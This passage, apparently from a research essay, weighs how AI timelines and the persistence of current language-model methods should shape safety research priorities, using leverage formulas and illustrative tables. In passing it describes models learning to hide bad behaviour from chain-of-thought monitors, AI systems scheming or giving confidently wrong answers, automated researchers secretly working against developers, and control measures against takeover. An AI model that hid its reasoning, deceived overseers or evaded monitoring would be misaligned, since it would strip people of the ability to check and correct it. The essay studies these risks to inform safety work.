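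A slowdown might also affect the development of new methods. Companies may respond to diminishing returns by changing how they build AI, as Abram's reaction to o1 illustrates. They would have plenty of computation for this, since the chips that could do one run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations could instead do 10,000 runs the size of GPT-4's. But 80,000 Hours claims, in the longer version of its argument, that slower growth in computation makes the discovery of a new paradigm less likely.

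Either effect would change the result only moderately if new methods take six years to develop. If the discovery rate in the worked case rises from 8% to 12% a year when current methods slow down, the share of arrivals in years 5 to 20 that come from current methods falls from 30% to 26%. If the discovery rate drops to 3% instead, that share rises to 38%. The effect is small because a method discovered after year five can't produce transformative AI until at least year eleven. If new methods took less time to develop, the companies' response would matter more.

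## How the link should shape research priorities

Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to spend the next three years on a technique that works only on language models. Her choice depends partly on how likely transformative AI is to use current methods. That chance is higher if transformative AI arrives early, but she doesn't know when it will arrive, so she has to average over the possible dates. She also has to consider which arrival dates would let her work do the most good.

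### Probability, leverage and continuity

For each possible date t, write p(t) for the probability that transformative AI arrives then, and c(t) for continuity, the chance that its developers still use current methods. Write L(t) for leverage, which is how much a unit of research done now would improve the outcome if transformative AI arrived at that date. The weight on research specific to current methods is then

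w = Σ p(t) L(t) c(t) / Σ p(t) L(t).

To use invented numbers, suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that the chance it is built with today's methods is 90% if it arrives early and 30% if it arrives late.

| Leverage | Calculation | Weight on current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 | 48% |
| Twice as high if arrival is early | (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 1.3 | 58% |
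| Twice as high if arrival is late | (0.3 × 0.9 + 1.4 × 0.3) / 1.7 | 41% |

If leverage is equal at every date, the weight is the overall chance that developers use current methods, and the link between dates and methods makes no difference. A planner who put continuity at 48% for every date would reach the same answer as one who put it at 90% early and 30% late. Leverage also makes no difference if continuity is the same at every date. People often argue that safety researchers should study language models because early arrival matters most, and that argument holds only if leverage and continuity both vary by date.

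Even with both, the effect is limited, because the weight is an average of 90% and 30%. Leverage would have to be almost twelve times as high with early arrival as with late arrival for the weight to reach 80%.

At a weight of 48%, a technique specific to current methods is as valuable as one that works on any system only if it does about 2.1 times as much good when it applies. The required multiple is 1.7 at a weight of 58% and about 2.4 at 41%. Specific techniques can easily reach these multiples, because a researcher who knows exactly what system she is working on can run experiments on it.

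The other 52% is split among several rival methods. If five alternatives were equally likely, research specific to one of them would have a weight of about 10%. Someone who doubts that language models will lead to transformative AI may therefore still find them the best single design to study.

### Reasons to concentrate on early arrival

Karnofsky's nearcasting scenario assumes early arrival. He argued that people would then have little time to react, so thinking done in advance would be worth more. Early arrival would also surprise most of the world, and the few people already paying attention would make an unusually large difference.

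The point about surprise depends on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015) models these in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assuming that people are so unsure how hard AI safety is that their guesses range over several factors of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much in the smaller field.

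The value of an extra year of safety research depends on the total work people will have done by the time transformative AI arrives, not on the size of the field today. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. If the total work on safety grows at that rate, it will be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large by 2039 as by 2029, and an extra year of research now would matter more by the same factor if transformative AI arrived in 2029 instead of 2039. As the online question *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* points out, the argument fails if returns don't diminish. For example, if a project achieves nothing until fifty people work on it, an extra person may be worth more in a larger field.

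Planners also know more about the circumstances of an early arrival than a late one. According to a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, which draws on Greenblatt's arguments, they can probably name the companies, countries and political leaders involved, and the general techniques. Researchers preparing for a distant date have to guess at all of these. Cotton-Barratt thought that early arrival might justify assuming a particular kind of AI, so that researchers solve at least some cases.

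DeepMind's "anytime" approach, which favors measures that developers could add quickly, rests on similar reasoning. Shah and colleagues accept that more theoretical approaches could give stronger and more general guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They prefer more ad hoc empirical methods that are available sooner, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

This policy makes sense for one company that may have to act at short notice, but if the whole field followed it, no one would start a project that takes ten years.

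### Reasons to prepare for late arrival

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gave several reasons to delay specific research. He relied on a survey implying that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. One reason was "nearsightedness", his term for how poorly people see distant problems. A researcher who starts decades ahead may work on the wrong risk or take the wrong approach to it, or may do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work that helped the field grow, or pointed it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much.

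The link between early arrival and current methods partly reflects how far ahead researchers can predict. A researcher who expects transformative AI in 2029 can predict its likely design fairly well, but one who expects it in 2050 probably can't. If arrival is late, Ord's argument therefore counts against research on language models, but it counts at least as much against guessing at their successor.

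One of Ord's considerations favours an early start even for a distant deadline. Some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as each storey of a skyscraper does, so adding people doesn't make it much faster. Ord was less certain of this than of his other points, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

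Serial depth is a reason not to do only short-timelines work now and leave the rest for later, if there is time. Suppose that transformative AI, if it arrives late, is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2032 to 2051, and that a line of theory takes ten years to develop. Researchers who begin at the start of 2027 finish in time for 75% of the late arrivals, compared with 50% if they wait until the start of 2032. Waiting therefore reduces the theory's expected value, given late arrival, by a third. The reduction is much smaller for research that a larger field could finish in two years.

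Growth can also favour late arrival. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that raising the total work by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date, for example because new researchers train and recruit others. The benefit of today's work then grows as fast as the field, which exactly cancels the advantage that early arrival gets from a smaller field in the future. The assumption is generous, since fields level off and sometimes shrink. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that effective altruism's funding grew about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but FTX, whose foundation it listed among the important funders, went bankrupt in November 2022.

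Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, applies the argument to projects that take five years or more, such as foundational research, a PhD or the founding of a research field. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this is sometimes the larger effect. But he thinks that people who already work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, while governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival.

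Two researchers writing for Forethought add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. They compared full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rated 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. They admit that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their estimate is best treated only as a reason to consider how good the surviving world would be.

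Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have more influence if transformative AI arrives early, even after allowing for the future being more valuable if it arrives in 2035. They think funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train new people. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies should concentrate more on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

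### Leverage can depend on the method as well

The formula gives leverage a single value for each date, but the value of research could also depend on which method developers use. Byrnes's case for early preparation rests on the method. He expects a new method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, which would leave almost no time to begin safety research once people noticed it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that such an AI would be egregiously misaligned and would scheme against people unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first.

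Forethought gives a reason to think that current methods are comparatively safe. Language models are first trained on human text, which teaches them a great deal about human values and so makes it easier to train them to act on those values. Instilling human goals in a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would probably be much harder. If early arrival means current methods, it should be less dangerous for this reason, though Forethought still thinks early arrival is riskier overall.

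If research does twice as much good when developers have moved to a new method, the weight on current methods falls from 48% to 32% in the example with equal leverage at both dates. But research on an unknown method could also be much less productive, because nobody can test ideas on the method itself. If it does half as much good, the weight rises to 65%. The range from 32 to 65% is wider than the 41 to 58% that came from doubling leverage at one date or the other, so a planner may learn more by asking whether useful work on unknown methods is possible than by refining her timeline.

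The number of people already working on each problem also matters. If returns are logarithmic, the field should divide its effort in proportion to the weights, and an extra researcher should join the problem whose share of researchers is lowest relative to its weight. Suppose that 90% of safety researchers work on current methods, with a weight of 48%, and 5% work on brain-like AI, with a weight of 10%. An extra researcher would then do almost four times as much good by joining the smaller group. That holds only if the two problems respond equally well to effort, and people who study language models would say that their problem responds better.

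How much extra research helps also depends on how likely disaster is without it. Research probably has the most effect when disaster is about as likely as not. If each unit of research lowers the odds of disaster by the same proportion, it reduces the probability about five times as much when that probability is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%. An optimist who puts the risk at 50% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival should therefore concentrate on early arrival, while a pessimist who puts it at 95% and 50% should concentrate on late arrival.

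### What published estimates of leverage imply

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates to use in his models. Early arrival meant within twenty years, before 2035, and late arrival meant the fifty years after that. The median respondent thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed at early arrival as at late arrival, and that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so in his first model an extra unit of work for early arrival was about three times as valuable as one for late arrival. His second model uses the amount of work already done. The median respondent thought three times as much of it concerned late arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so in this model work for late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early arrival.

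Setting aside its lower probability, early arrival has 15 times as much leverage as late arrival in one model and 3 times as much in the other. In the example with 30% early and 70% late arrival, the weight on current methods would be 82% using the first ratio and 64% using the second. But individual answers varied enormously. In the first model, work for early arrival is about an eighth as valuable as work for late arrival if we combine the lowest answers to each question, and about 150 times as valuable if we combine the highest.

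The answers also date from a time when few people worked on AI that might arrive soon, and the balance between work on early and late arrival may since have reversed. If there is now three times as much past work on early arrival as on late arrival, then under the second model late arrival has three times the leverage, and the weight on current methods falls to 38%. Delaney suggests measuring the balance, which nobody seems to have done.

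The Multiplier post gives newer numbers. It starts with Greenblatt's dates for when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which can be some years before or after a system arrives. It then multiplies each period by a guess at leverage, loosely based on an internal survey from 2024. The figures in the last column of this table are invented for continuity and are not from the post.

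| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage | Continuity (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 90% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 75% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 50% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 30% |

In the post's example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worthwhile under Greenblatt's dates alone, but not after adjusting for leverage, because the student would miss the most important years.

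With the invented continuity figures, the adjustment raises the weight on current methods from 54% to 71%, which is probably too much. The post gives early periods more leverage partly because we know roughly which techniques developers will use. The continuity column already includes this, so multiplying by both leverage and continuity counts it twice. Reducing the leverage figures to 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 to allow for the overlap lowers the weight to 65%. Leverage in the formula should mean how much the research helps if its assumption about methods is correct.

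### What each kind of research assumes

"Current methods" is too broad a label for choosing between projects, because different kinds of research depend on different features of the AI. They also need different amounts of time. The table compares four kinds, using invented probabilities that the results would be usable when transformative AI arrives. The right-hand columns again assume a 30% chance of early arrival and a 70% chance of late arrival.

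| Research | Main assumption | Usable if early | Usable if late | Overall, equal leverage | Overall, early leverage doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of transformers | The system is a transformer | 40% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The system reasons in text that people can follow | 60% | 20% | 32% | 38% |
| Oversight of any trainable system | Developers shape behaviour by training | 60% | 80% | 74% | 71% |
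| Theory of goals | The system pursues goals | 10% | 60% | 45% | 37% |

Interpretability research studies how a neural network works inside. The 40% could be the product of an 80% chance that an early system is a transformer and a 50% chance that the research is good enough by then. If arrival is late, the research has more time to succeed, but transformers may no longer be in use. Some of the work would still be useful if the design changed. A general method for finding which internal patterns stand for which concepts might apply to other neural networks, but a detailed account of the transformer's attention mechanism would not.

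Monitoring written reasoning means reading the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is already usable, so time is hardly a constraint. But it assumes that models reason in text people can read, and that could stop being true without any change that most people would call a new paradigm, for instance if developers let models do more of their thinking in unreadable numbers. Training could also make monitoring less reliable. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train a system, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

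Developers and governments can influence whether this assumption holds. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argued for banning unmonitorable chain of thought now. If governments enforced such a ban, the 60% and 20% in the table would rise. Researchers whose work depends on a feature of current systems can therefore help preserve it, as well as forecast whether it will last.

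Shah and colleagues see no reason for current methods to stop at human ability, so they expect that overseeing systems more capable than people will require help from other AI systems. Their second line of defence, which borrows from computer security, depends less on how the AI is built. It treats the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and constantly monitoring what it does, and should work much the same way with any kind of network.

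Greenblatt has said that most of his work assumes only trainable systems and a relatively slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A change of method could make the takeoff assumption false. Forethought notes that the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and constrain stronger ones, and that these work less well if abilities rise quickly. Shah and colleagues likewise assume no large jump in ability when computation and research effort increase gradually. Their assumption allows fast progress in calendar time, but not a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete.

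Byrnes expects roughly such a jump, which could make an oversight technique fail even though the new system is trainable. If a jump like this accompanied a fifth of late arrivals and made the technique useless, the 80% in the table would fall to 64%, and the overall figure with equal leverage would fall from 74% to 63%. The 63% is still higher than the figures for the other kinds of research.

"Theory of goals" in the table refers to research into what it is for a system to have a goal, how its goals might change as it learns, and how it should make decisions. This research would apply to language models and to almost anything that might replace them, so the link between early arrival and current methods is no argument against it. People who object to it because timelines are short are objecting to how long it takes. It has a low chance of being usable early because it would probably be unfinished.

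The figures, 26% for interpretability and 74% for oversight, measure only how often the results could be used. Someone who prefers interpretability therefore has to believe that it would do almost three times as much good when it applies. This is possible, because a reliable way to read a system's intentions would solve problems that better supervision only reduces.

### Leaving later safety research to AI

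If AI systems take over AI research, they could do safety research as well. Today's researchers would then need to make only the first automated researchers trustworthy, since those could work on making later kinds of AI safe. If the first automated researchers arrive early, they will probably be built with current methods, even if their successors are not.

This would make research on current methods more valuable than a forecast about transformative AI suggests. Suppose that the 90% and 30% in the original example are the chances that the first automated researchers use current methods, and that in half the cases where they do, they switch to a new method before transformative AI arrives. With equal leverage, someone who aims directly at transformative AI should give current methods a weight of 24%. Someone who aims at the first automated researchers should give them 48%, as long as those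 researchers can make any successor safe. If they can do so in only 60% of the cases where the method changes, the weight is 38%.

Shah and colleagues think automated research could speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice problems, and that AI may need to take on more of the safety work. They say their plan could be adapted to building an AI that can do safety research, though that isn't its main aim.

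An automated safety researcher has to be honest and good at problems where nobody can easily check the answer. One example of misalignment from Shah and colleagues is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and that survive human scrutiny. In safety research, such an answer could be a flawed proof that the next model is safe. An honest system could do similar damage by producing plausible work with mistakes that neither it nor its overseers notice.

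Delegation could also make slow theoretical work more worthwhile. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 online post, argues that even a very incomplete theory can be useful, because people could give it to capable AI systems to finish. Without it, those systems would have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. The post's examples are decision theory and the foundations of agency, which human researchers might need decades to make practical.

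In the table, theory of goals had a 10% chance of being usable if arrival is early. Suppose automated researchers have a 25% chance of finishing the theory when humans don't finish it in time. The 10% then becomes about 33%, and the overall figure with equal leverage rises from 45% to 52%, so theory would depend less on late arrival.

One reader of the post objected that short timelines still cut the value of such research by roughly a factor of ten, because theory takes time away from work on existing systems. That reader also worried that a flawed theory could lead future AI in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that AI companies would decide what their automated researchers study, so an idea that company leaders don't respect might never be studied. A third replied that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research. This is true only while companies keep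 selling access, and even then outsiders would have far less computing power.

Delegation also gives researchers a reason to postpone some work. One reader suggested leaving projects that are mostly engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do far more work on a problem than people could do now, and in time to matter, working on the problem today loses about half its value, and at 90% it loses about nine tenths. Ord remarks in *Broad Timelines* that a person's best option is often several times as good as the next best, so losing half the value often shouldn't change what someone works on, but losing nine tenths usually should.

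People need to work on some questions before automated researchers arrive. The clearest example is whether to trust those researchers, since a system that secretly worked against its developers would have reason to give a reassuring answer. People could have AI systems check one another, but they would first need evidence that the systems weren't making the same mistakes or cooperating to hide them. Humans also have to decide, at least at the start, which problems to hand over and what a good answer would look like, which they can't do well for a subject nobody has studied.

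Other work takes a long time however clever the researchers are. One reader of the 2025 post compared safety research with research on ageing, where scientists have to follow slow processes for years. Even if AI eventually analyses the data, someone has to start collecting it now. In AI safety, it takes years to train people who can judge automated research, and to agree on rules for when a company may rely on it.

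Delegating safety research to AI probably works worst if transformative AI arrives early, which is also when current methods are most likely. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects people to have little time to use human-level AI labour under human control before superintelligence arrives, though this period would probably be longer with later arrival. If the period lasts only a few months, people will have to decide beforehand which safety problems the automated researchers should work on first and how to check their work.
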